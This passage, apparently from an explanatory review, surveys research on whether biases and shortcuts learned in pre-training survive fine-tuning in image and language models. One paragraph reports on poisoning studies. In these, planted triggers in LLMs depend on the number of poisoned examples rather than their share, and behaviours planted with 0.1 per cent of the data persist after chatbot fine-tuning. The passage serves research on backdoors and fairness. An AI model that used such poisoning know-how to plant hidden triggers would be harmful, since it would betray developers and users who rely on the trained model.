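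Salman and colleagues used a milder version that kept every label correct. They put a yellow square on a share of ImageNet's dog pictures, for example 10 per cent, which made the square evidence for a dog. Dogs account for 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The researchers trained one ResNet-18, a small image network, on this altered ImageNet and another on the original, then adapted both to target datasets without any squares.

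They measured the effect with the attack success rate:

ASR = Pr[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y]

Here C is the classifier, T adds the square to an image, and y is the correct label. If a model gets 8,000 test images right but gets 2,000 of those wrong once the square is added, its rate is 25 per cent. A square can also cause errors just by covering part of an object, so the informative figure is the difference in rate between the models with altered and clean pre-training.

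With linear probing, the model with altered pre-training was consistently more sensitive to the square across a range of target datasets. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but did not remove it, though this result depends on the network. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with several other standard architectures, using CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, as the target. With linear probing, the bias transferred in every architecture. With full fine-tuning, every architecture except ResNet-18 seemed more robust to the square. The main experiments all use ResNet-18, so they probably overstate how much of a planted bias survives full fine-tuning in other networks.

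The linear argument doesn't directly explain the linear probing result, because the new final layer starts from random weights and so inherits no final weight like the 2 in the example. The square can still affect predictions through the frozen features. If it activates features that also respond to dogs, the new layer will use those features to recognise the dogs in CIFAR-10, and a square on a picture of a ship will then push the prediction towards "dog". This explanation is plausible, but the success rate cannot confirm it because it counts every error equally, whichever class the model predicts.

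Salman and colleagues also varied the share of source images with the square. A larger share made the source model more sensitive to the square. After adaptation, however, a larger share did not reliably increase the effect, and the bias transferred even when only a small share of the source images had the square. This may be because the share mainly affects how strongly the source model's final layer links squares to dogs, and adaptation replaces that layer.

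Later experiments with language models produced a similar result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the success of a planted trigger depended on the number of examples that contained it, and hardly at all on their share of the data, so a developer can't assume that a cue is harmless because it was rare in pre-training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect, but at different speeds in models that had all responded to their triggers almost perfectly at first. The initial strength of a planted link is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

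### Target data that contradict the shortcut

A developer who knows about a shortcut can add the cue to the target data in a way that doesn't predict the class, instead of just leaving it out. Salman and colleagues did this by adding the yellow square to target images at random, equally often in every class.

In the three-coordinate example, this gives the third weight a gradient. Suppose the two target examples also appear with the square, as (1, 1, 1) with label 1 and (1, −1, 1) with label 0. With weights (0.26, 1.00, 2), their scores are 3.26 and 1.26, which give probabilities of 0.96 and 0.78. The third component of the combined gradient is (0.96 − 1) + (0.78 − 0) = 0.74, so one step of size 1 lowers the third weight from 2 to 1.26. If the data contain images both with and without squares, further training keeps lowering this weight, because the square does not help separate the labels.

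This removed the bias with full fine-tuning, but some of it remained with linear probing. A linear layer should be able to ignore the square in the example because the square has its own coordinate, but the features of a real network are rarely so neatly separated. If the same features respond to squares and dogs, the new final layer cannot ignore the squares without losing information about dogs. Full fine-tuning can change the features themselves. It also may not need perfectly balanced data. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) found that modest changes to the fine-tuning data can correct an inherited bias.

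### Dogs with people, and age with gender

Natural biases are usually more complex than a yellow square, so Salman and colleagues ran a more realistic test using MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained two source models to distinguish dogs from cats. The first model's training pictures showed people with the dogs but never with the cats, while the second model's had no people. They then adapted both models to 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people.

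This is close to the worked example, with people as the coordinate that is always 0. The model with biased pre-training remained highly sensitive to the presence of people after both linear probing and full fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because even the source model that had never seen people was slightly sensitive to them. Salman and colleagues suspect this was because of other objects in the pictures.

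Their second test used CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits, and asked models to tell young faces from old ones. Salman and colleagues made two source datasets and three target datasets of 10,000 pictures each:

| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, biased | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Source, balanced | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
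| Target, only women | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target, 80 per cent women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Target, 50 per cent women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

A model that labels every man "old" and every woman "young" gets 80 per cent of the biased source dataset right but only 50 per cent of each target dataset, which is no better than guessing. Yet the bias survived, as models from the biased source were more sensitive to gender than models from the balanced source on all three target datasets and with both methods of adaptation.

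Here full fine-tuning on balanced data did not remove the bias, although it had removed the one tied to the yellow square. A likely reason is that visual signs of age and gender overlap in a face, whereas the square is unrelated to anything else in the picture. The amount of training may also matter, since Salman and colleagues list only 20 passes over the data for these models. The experiment shows that a natural bias can survive balanced target data, but the source models were trained on just 10,000 portraits, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens with models pre-trained on millions of images.

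### Tennis balls and fences in CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues deliberately strengthened the bias in their MS-COCO and CelebA experiments. They also looked for biases that pass from ordinary ImageNet to other datasets. They picked visual features that were easy to paste onto any picture, such as a yellow circle, which ImageNet models associate with tennis balls, and a chain-link pattern, which they associate with fences. Pasting these onto ImageNet pictures shifted the source model's predictions towards "tennis ball" and "chainlink fence", which confirmed that the model relied on them.

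CIFAR-10 has neither category. Salman and colleagues pasted the same features onto its test images and compared models adapted from ImageNet with models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The models trained from scratch still spread their predictions almost evenly over the ten classes, as they should, since the test set has equal numbers of each. The adapted models heavily favoured particular classes, after both linear probing and full fine-tuning. The fence pattern had a similar effect on models adapted to classify birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow circle on models adapted to aircraft, birds, scenes and CIFAR-100. A hat, which ImageNet models associate with "cowboy hat", also skewed predictions on CIFAR-10.

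These results are the most practically relevant in the study because many developers use the source model. They also show that an inherited shortcut does not have to start as a mistake. An ImageNet model is right to respond to a chain-link pattern, since it is a core feature of chain-link fences. The response becomes harmful only after adaptation, when the model has no fence category and assigns the picture to another class.

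A pre-trained network has many more features than one trained only on CIFAR-10, so it might react strongly to any large pattern pasted over a picture. The comparison with models trained from scratch does not rule this out. Pasting on patterns that match no ImageNet category would help test whether the ImageNet categories themselves are responsible.

### Networks that change their features

The linear argument applies only loosely to full fine-tuning of a deep network. A linear classifier has a separate weight for each coordinate, but the same hidden units in a deep network respond to many things, so training on images without a yellow square can still change the network's response to the square. That change might weaken the shortcut, as seems to have happened in most of the architectures Salman and colleagues tested.

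*Optimal Representation Size* (2026), a mathematical analysis of linear probing, describes where this kind of argument stops being exact. It divides features into directions the source model has learned and directions it has not. Linear probing keeps this division fixed, but full fine-tuning can rotate the learned directions, so the division may not hold throughout training. The analysis should still be a useful approximation when the features change little. This can happen if the new final layer starts with small weights, because most of the adaptation then takes place in that layer.

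Even when a network learns new features, it may keep the old ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a simple network whose final weights adapt much faster than its hidden ones. Early in fine-tuning, effectively the only hidden units that change are those that pre-training left almost unused. These units can learn a missing feature from a number of examples proportional to the number of input variables, while the other units keep what they learned in pre-training. This is an advantage in the paper's setting, where the inherited features are assumed to be useful, but a unit that detects a shortcut would presumably survive in the same way.

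Salman and colleagues also trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The linear argument leaves this out, but it hardly matters in the MS-COCO experiment, where the settings they list would reduce an otherwise unchanged weight by less than a thousandth. The penalty in the CelebA experiment was 200 times as large, and a rough calculation suggests that it could shrink such a weight by about 40 per cent. A bias that survives in that experiment has therefore persisted despite some direct shrinking of the weights, as well as the balanced data.

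### Evidence from other source models

Most work on bias transfer concerns language models. The survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) names Salman and colleagues as the only exception in computer vision, but Wang and Russakovsky also studied images. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) did too, comparing six source models in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*.

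Ranjit and colleagues measured how similar a network's features are for pictures of an object alone and pictures of the same object with a man or a woman. They did this before and after full fine-tuning, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities. A value of 1 means fine-tuning left their order unchanged, and a value near 0 means the old order does not predict the new one.

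| Source model | Pre-training | Correlation after COCO | Correlation after Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1k labels | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k labels | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT (a ResNet-50) | ImageNet-21k labels | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million captioned images | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR (a ResNet-50) | ImageNet-1k, self-supervised | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MoCo (a ResNet-50) | ImageNet-1k, self-supervised | 0.37 | 0.27 |

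ResNet-18 kept the least after fine-tuning on COCO, but in the yellow-square experiment its bias survived full fine-tuning better than any other network's. The two studies measure different things, so these results do not directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to say which architectures are most at risk. Five of the six models kept less after fine-tuning on Open Images than on COCO, which is much smaller. However, each correlation is based on only a few pairs, and a high value can reflect harmless associations as well as biased ones.

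In a separate test, Ranjit and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken or strengthen a bias. They measured how much more closely a model associates men with surfboards and women with fashion than the reverse. Fine-tuning on Open Images lowered this measure from 1.03 to 0.58 in CLIP but raised it from 0.74 to 1.04 in BiT.

The closest large-scale counterpart to the yellow square comes from language models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data to plant four kinds of unwanted behaviour in models with up to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Three of the four measurably persisted after the usual fine-tuning for chatbots.

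In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether biases that nobody planted come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pre-trained language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, three times per combination, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. One is anchoring, where a model gives a higher number because the question mentions a high one. These biases are not shortcuts in the strict sense, but they also make a model's answer depend on an irrelevant cue.

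Models that shared pre-training had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are close together and far from other groups. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pre-training, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. Pre-training therefore had the larger influence, but even 0.104 indicates quite loose groups. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the pre-training data may not explain the whole difference.

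The training method may also have made persistence more likely. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned. All four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

Many users now adapt a language model by writing a prompt, which changes none of its weights. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study by Apple researchers, found that a model's biases before and after prompting were strongly correlated, with correlations of at least 0.94 for gender in a test of what pronouns refer to and at least 0.98 for age in question answering. None of the prompts the researchers tried as a remedy worked consistently across models and tasks, which is unsurprising because the features that carry the bias stay the same.

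An inherited shortcut can also survive because the target data supports it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a network that relied on text in the corners of chest X-rays. Of the 123 images on which it did so, 121 were still affected after full fine-tuning. But in that dataset the text correlates with how common disease is at each institution, so fine-tuning would not be expected to remove the shortcut. The result is therefore weak evidence that inheritance alone preserves a shortcut.

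Pre-training can make a network slightly less biased. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025), fine-tuned vision transformers relied a little less on an object's position in the image than transformers trained from scratch on the same data. The paper suggests that position biases learned in pre-training may interfere with learning those of the target dataset.

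The strongest evidence against consistent bias transfer comes from Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias, such as a tendency to retrieve mostly men or mostly women for a neutral description. They connected each one to the same language model through a small network and trained only that network to caption images and answer questions. They then tested whether bias before training correlated with bias after it, across 28 combinations of measures and attributes such as gender and skin tone. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

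With only ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. It also could not detect a bias that all ten models shared and passed on equally, because correlation depends on differences between models. Salman and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each biased source model with a clean one.

The same CLIP study also offers an explanation for the lack of a link. The average similarity between the ten models' representations rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 at the output of the trained connection. All ten connections had to produce features that the same frozen language model could use, and this seems to have removed many of the differences between them. If so, the result applies mainly to multimodal models built this way, because an image classifier with a new final layer has no frozen language model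 to make its features more like those of other classifiers.

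## How much target data overwrites an inherited bias?

A developer who suspects an inherited bias can collect more target data or change what the data contain. Wang and Russakovsky tested both options on images in 2023. They fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-50 in all their experiments, so they describe their results as an upper bound on the effect of fine-tuning.

### A source model trained on gender

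Wang and Russakovsky first made a source model with a severe bias by training a network from scratch to tell men from women in CelebA's celebrity portraits. As controls, they trained three other networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each of the four on 11 other CelebA attributes, one at a time, leaving out attributes that look different on men and women.

They measure bias as the gap in false positive rates, FPR(women) − FPR(men). The false positive rate is the share of people without an attribute whom the model labels as having it. If a model wrongly reports earrings on 30 per cent of women without them and 10 per cent of men without them, the gap is 0.20.

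With 1,024 target images, the gendered source model led to a larger gap than the most biased control on only four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and made no difference on the other seven. This is fairly encouraging, since few developers would start from a network trained only on gender.

Wang and Russakovsky found three factors that separate the two cases. One is the correlation level, the share of women among the people in the target data who have the attribute. Another is salience, or how easy gender is to learn compared with the attribute. They measured it by training a model on pictures where gender and the attribute always went together, so that either cue was enough to predict the label, and then testing it on pictures where they did not. If the predictions followed gender more closely than the attribute, gender was more salient. Among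 the attributes, glasses are very salient and a slightly open mouth is not.

They fitted a regression to 22 observations, with each attribute at its natural correlation level and again at 80 per cent. The coefficient was 2.19 for correlation level (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (0.27 to 2.34). A biased source model therefore does more harm when gender predicts the attribute well in the target data, and when the attribute is hard to see. The intervals are too wide to estimate the size of either effect precisely.

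The third factor is the number of target images, which Wang and Russakovsky varied from 16 to about 130,000. For earrings, the gendered and control models had about the same gap from around 512 images. Eyebags, which are harder to see and more closely tied to gender, took around 4,096. By then the choice of source model no longer affected the bias, though the target data could still cause a gap. Models trained from scratch had smaller gaps than either pre-trained model when data were scarce, but they were much less accurate.

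More data did not always help. In a supplementary experiment on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Wang and Russakovsky selected the half of the images in which the objects best predicted a person's gender. On this skewed half, the difference between the gendered and control models grew when the number of target images rose from 1,000 to 10,000. The researchers suspect that the shortcut was so useful on these images that further training kept rewarding it. On the less skewed half, the source model made no difference. Similarly, in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, where text in the corners of the target X-rays helped predict the label, the share of affected images rose from 61.5 to 62.5 per cent during full fine-tuning.

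A recent theoretical result may explain why the correlation in the target data matters so much. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies simple models in which each input feature has its own weight. Fine-tuning these models has the same effect as penalizing the size of each new weight, with no penalty on an inherited weight that keeps its sign. A network that already detects gender could therefore use it without a penalty whenever gender helps predict the target label, while a new eyebag detector would be penalized. Real networks are far more complicated than these models.

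### Changing the mix of target images

In their next experiments, Wang and Russakovsky used ordinary source models, including MoCo (self-supervised on ImageNet) and Places (trained to recognise scenes). They built a target task in which women made up 20 per cent of the people with eyebags, and kept the test set at that level. They then changed the training set, either by swapping in different pictures while keeping the total at 1,024, or by giving some existing pictures more weight. The table shows the results for MoCo. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

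| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, new pictures | Gap, new pictures | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30 per cent | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40 per cent | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A gap of −0.46 means that men without eyebags were 46 percentage points more likely than women without them to be labelled as having eyebags. Replacing men with women in one in ten of the eyebag pictures, which raised the share of women from 20 to 30 per cent, was enough to reduce the gap by about two-fifths without lowering AUC. Reweighting worked less well, but it needs no new pictures. With only 128 target images, reducing the gap took larger changes.

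This experiment cannot separate inherited bias from bias learned in the target data, because the researchers deliberately skewed the target data too. It does show that a developer can reduce the total bias without knowing its source, which is probably what most developers care about.

The results on COCO were similar but noisier. The models were trained to detect chairs using 5,000 images, with women in 20 per cent of the chair pictures. The Places model had a higher AUC than MoCo (0.84 against 0.81) but also a larger gap (−0.024 against −0.015). Raising the share of women to 40 per cent reduced the Places model's gap to −0.002 and left its AUC at 0.84. The initial gaps were small, so the CelebA results are stronger evidence.

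### When the source model has never seen part of a category

Wang and Russakovsky also studied underrepresentation, where the source data lack one kind of example. A network that learned "soap" only from pump bottles, for example, might do badly on bars of soap. They simulated this with pairs of face attributes, such as blond and brown hair as two kinds of "light hair". They pre-trained one model on only the first kind and another on only the second. After fine-tuning on 128 images split equally between the two kinds, the model that had not seen the second kind in pre-training had an AUC 0.124 lower on that kind than the other model. With 1,024 images, the difference shrank to 0.036.

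They then limited the second kind to 10 per cent of the positive examples in the target data. Raising that share to 30 per cent made up for the missing pre-training in six of 12 pairs with 128 images, and in eight of 12 with 1,024.

A more realistic test used Dollar Street, a geographically diverse set of photographs of household objects. The target set had 128 images, 90 per cent from COCO, which mostly shows richer regions, and 10 per cent from Dollar Street. On Dollar Street test images, a model pre-trained on ImageNet scored 8.4 per cent, and one pre-trained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse dataset, scored 13.1 per cent. When Dollar Street's share of the target set doubled to 20 per cent, from about 13 images to about 26, the ImageNet model scored 21.7 per cent.

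It is unclear how much weight these figures deserve. A prediction counted as correct if the right object was among the model's top five labels. If the models chose from only the 15 objects in the task, random guessing would score 33 per cent. Either they chose from a longer list or they had barely learned the task.

### Frozen layers and full fine-tuning

Wang and Russakovsky are more hopeful than Salman and colleagues, and think the difference is probably due to the layers that Salman and colleagues froze. This can explain only part of the difference, because some biases in the earlier study also survived full fine-tuning. One survived training on 10,000 portraits with equal numbers of men and women, more than twice as many images as it took for the eyebag results to converge.

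The source task may explain some of this. In the portrait experiment, the source and target tasks were the same, so the features worked well from the start and needed little change. A network trained only on gender has to learn much more to detect eyebags, and may lose more of its old features. The measures also differ, and a weak reliance on gender can show up in a direct test of sensitivity yet cause few extra false positives on ordinary photographs.

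The linear probing results of Salman and colleagues are more relevant to developers who receive only a model's features from a provider or lack the resources to retrain the whole network. Wang and Russakovsky's results apply to developers who can train all the weights, though their experiments cover only one architecture. Methods such as LoRA fall between these cases, since they can change the features without retraining the whole network.

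### Predicting bias in language models

If target data can overwrite an inherited bias, bias measured in the source model should be a poor predictor of bias in the fine-tuned model. Steed and colleagues tested this on two tasks with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The first task was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed, using a dataset of over 400,000 biographies. They measured how strongly the source model linked each occupation to "she" or "he", and then how much more often the fine-tuned model recognised the occupation for one group than for the other. The second task was to detect toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia, with 50 identity terms such as "gay" and "Jewish".

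Bias before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. But the pre-training text and the target data probably share many stereotypes, which would produce a correlation even if the model inherited nothing. So Steed and colleagues also fine-tuned a version with random starting weights. Its occupational gaps followed nearly the same pattern as those of the pre-trained model, with a correlation of 0.93. For identity terms the correlation was only 0.64, so inheritance could explain more of the bias there.

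Removing gender associations from the source model's word representations barely helped either. The fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". In a regression, a 10 per cent increase in the share of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in women's relative recognition rate, while a large reduction in the source model's bias was associated with a 0.5 per cent change. This fits the image results, since fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of target examples should leave little of the source model's influence.

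However, Steed and colleagues could not repair the bias by rebalancing the target data. With equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the pattern of gaps stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). They point out that rebalancing changes how often words occur but not the sentences around them. Men and women in the same job may also describe their work differently, and a model can learn from that even in a balanced dataset.

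For the toxicity task, they removed all comments that mentioned an identity term. The pattern of bias disappeared in the model with random starting weights (0.09) but persisted in the pre-trained one (0.93). This follows from the linear argument, because training cannot correct a model's response to a word that never appears. But the pattern also persisted (0.99) when they removed only the toxic mentions, so that every remaining comment with the word "gay" was harmless. Those comments should have worked like Wang and Russakovsky's added pictures. Perhaps there were too few of those comments, since identity terms are fairly rare in this dataset.

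These correlations show whether the same occupations or terms have the largest gaps, but not how large the gaps are. *Bias after Prompting* compared two language models before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests). It measured how much a model's choice between two occupations depends on whether the sentence says "he" or "she". The correlation between the biases before and after tuning was 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B, yet the average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 per cent in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 per cent in Falcon.

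Examples in a prompt had a similar effect. When Llama 3 8B was given 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes, mostly about the occupations where it was most biased, its average bias fell by almost half, from 27.8 to 15.1 per cent. The bias still transferred, since the correlation with the model's original biases was 0.91.

### Repairing the source model first

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to correct a source model's bias once so that later users would not have to. Their main example is hate-speech detectors that flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". They trained RoBERTa on one hate-speech dataset with an added penalty to discourage it from basing its decision on a group word, such as "Muslim", alone. The penalty is α·Σφ(w, x)², where φ(w, x) is the change in the prediction when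 the group word w is removed from the text x. They then replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without the penalty.

The models were tested on 77,000 artificial sentences that mention groups. The score adds up how far the false positive rate for each group word is from the overall rate, so lower is better. The datasets come from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. In the first column, each stage uses a different half of the Gab data.

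| Training | Gab, then Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both, penalty in the first stage | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Second dataset only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The repair clearly carried over when both stages used the same kind of data. Between different datasets, most of the improvement came from the extra training on hate speech, with or without the penalty. The penalty added less than two points, which is within the variation between runs. On real newspaper sentences that mention groups, the penalty's benefit was clearer for the model moved from Gab to Stormfront, whose accuracy rose from 77.0 to 81.2 per cent. In all three columns, applying the penalty directly to the target task worked much better.

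The approach also failed in some cases. On a task that involved identifying what pronouns refer to, first training on biographies increased the gender gap from 8.0 to 10.5 points, and the repair only reduced it to 9.3. Repairing several biases at once gave unstable results.

Freezing the repaired layers made the bias worse in two of three tests. For the model moved from Gab to Stormfront, freezing reduced accuracy on the newspaper sentences from 81.2 to 64.6 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen network has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies on simple shortcuts.

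### Associations inside image models

The surfboard test by Ranjit and colleagues shows more directly what the target data change. The table gives the results for all six of their image models on this test and on a version with cars instead of surfboards. Higher values mean the model links men more closely with surfboards or cars, and women with fashion. The target dataset was Open Images, which has about nine million pictures.

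| Source model | Surfboards, before | Surfboards, after | Cars, before | Cars, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| SimCLR | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| MoCo | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BiT | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| CLIP | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The first four models, all pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, ended up with similar values, even though MoCo had started with much stronger associations than the other three. The same target data reversed the surfboard association in all four and strengthened the car association in three. BiT and CLIP, which had much more pre-training data, kept strong associations with both. This suggests that the number of target examples needed also depends on the source model, though the test measures features, not the errors users would see.

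Source-model bias scores can also be unreliable because they depend on the images used to measure them. In a study of social bias in CLIP, Ramos and colleagues ranked 29 models by gender bias on a whole image collection and again on subsets of it. The overall ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on watermarked pictures but −0.01 with the ranking on sports pictures. The fourth least biased model overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. A single overall score could easily fail to predict bias in a new task, even if the model passes on some of its biases.

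Position bias also seems to depend mainly on the target data. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* measures it as the share of a prediction that comes from the network's position signal rather than the image content. The score was about 0.2 for a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. Among models trained from scratch, it was lowest on satellite images, where position carries no information, and high on photographs of house numbers, where the task is to read the middle digit. The slight reduction with pre-training may be chance, because each model had only one training run.

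## Why do pre-trained models learn more from rare counterexamples?

Pre-training can pass shortcuts on to a new task, but it can also protect a model from shortcuts in the target data. The early evidence for protection came from tests of other kinds of robustness. In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues argued that pre-training mostly saves time, because image networks trained from scratch for long enough become just as accurate. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) that most of the benefit does not show up in accuracy on clean data. They pre-trained networks on a shrunken version of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Pre-training made the networks more resistant to wrong labels and deliberate attacks, and made their confidence a better indicator of whether they were right.

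Their result on class imbalance comes closest to the problem of rare counterexamples. They reduced CIFAR-10 so that its largest class had 5,000 images and its smallest 250. On the smaller classes, a network trained from scratch had an error rate of 26.0 per cent, and a pre-trained one 8.8 per cent. The best of three methods designed for imbalance reached 21.7 per cent. However, a counterexample differs from a rare class because it shares its label with many examples that a shortcut gets right. None of these tests contained a known spurious correlation.

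Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) did something similar for language in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained 13 models on one kind of text and tested them on another, using seven datasets. After training on the telephone conversations in MultiNLI, BERT scored 81.4 per cent on telephone conversations, 82.3 per cent on letters and 80.8 per cent on face-to-face conversations. On a test of sentence similarity, an older type of network lost over 35 per cent of its performance under the shift, while RoBERTa gained slightly. But these changes of genre or topic did not target any particular shortcut. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) exposed ten models to noisy data and found that the pre-trained transformers were less robust than the older models.

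### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues tested pre-training against known shortcuts. They fine-tuned each model on MultiNLI or QQP for 20 passes over the data, then tested it on HANS or PAWS, where the word-overlap shortcuts fail. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but ten times as much pre-training text. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Pre-training text | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
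|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, from scratch | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, where guessing gives 50 per cent, pre-training clearly helped. Both more text and a larger model added to the gain, and RoBERTa-base beat BERT-large despite being smaller. On PAWS, pre-training brought almost nothing, and BERT-base did worse than the same network trained from scratch. (Whether the gain on HANS amounts to effective robustness is a separate question.)

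MultiNLI contains the 727 counterexamples that Tu and colleagues had counted. They therefore doubted the natural explanation for the HANS results, that a model which has read enough varied text can handle patterns missing from the target data. To test whether such pairs matter, they ranked all the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed them, starting with the highest. Once they had removed 6.4 per cent of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS, like the ones without pre-training, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm.

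But 6.4 per cent of MultiNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so most of the removed pairs contradict the shortcut only in part. The experiment shows that pairs with high overlap matter, but not that the 727 account for most of the effect.

A second experiment, on question pairs, is more tightly controlled. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP together with three datasets of premises and hypotheses, with a separate final layer for each dataset. This raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1 to 45.9 per cent. When they removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, about 0.06 per cent of the dataset, accuracy fell to 38.2 per cent. Removing 228 random pairs left it at 44.3 per cent. Removing the 727 counterexamples from MultiNLI instead made little difference, so most of the benefit of the extra tasks depended on the 228 counterexamples in QQP, the target data.

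The HANS results by sentence type fit this account only partly. About 85 per cent of the 727 counterexamples resemble one type of HANS pair, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, usually in a new order. BERT-base got 75.8 per cent on that type but only 52.7 per cent where the hypothesis is an unbroken piece of the premise, as with the premise "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the hypothesis "The manager saw the tourists". However, RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by 11 to 13 points on every type, so extra pre-training seems to have helped about as much where the target data had few counterexamples as where it had many.

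### Harder patterns and longer training

QQP has counterexamples of its own, but the pattern in PAWS is harder to learn. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 examples from HANS or from PAWS. Every model quickly reached 100 per cent on HANS. Accuracy on PAWS rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach 90 per cent even with all the examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words to HANS's 9.2, and have more complex grammar. Because HANS is built from templates, a model that scores perfectly after training on it may have learned the templates more than English.

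Counterexamples also take longer to learn. As BERT-base trained on MultiNLI, its ordinary accuracy levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80 per cent overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero.

The gradient of a linear classifier suggests why, since each example changes the weights in proportion to its current error. Early in training, the many examples that fit the shortcut account for most of the change and push the model towards it. Once the model classifies those examples correctly and with confidence, their errors are nearly zero, and much of the remaining change comes from the counterexamples. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off will stop before the counterexamples have had much effect.

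Tu and colleagues also compare their 62.5 per cent on HANS with an earlier result of 53.8 for BERT-base after shorter training. That comparison is weak because scores for this model vary a lot between laboratories. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, got 62.9 after only three passes through the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 52.4, and 9.5 on the HANS pairs that most directly break the word-overlap rule. All these models score between 84 and 85 per cent on MultiNLI. Tu and colleagues' training curves are better evidence that training time matters.

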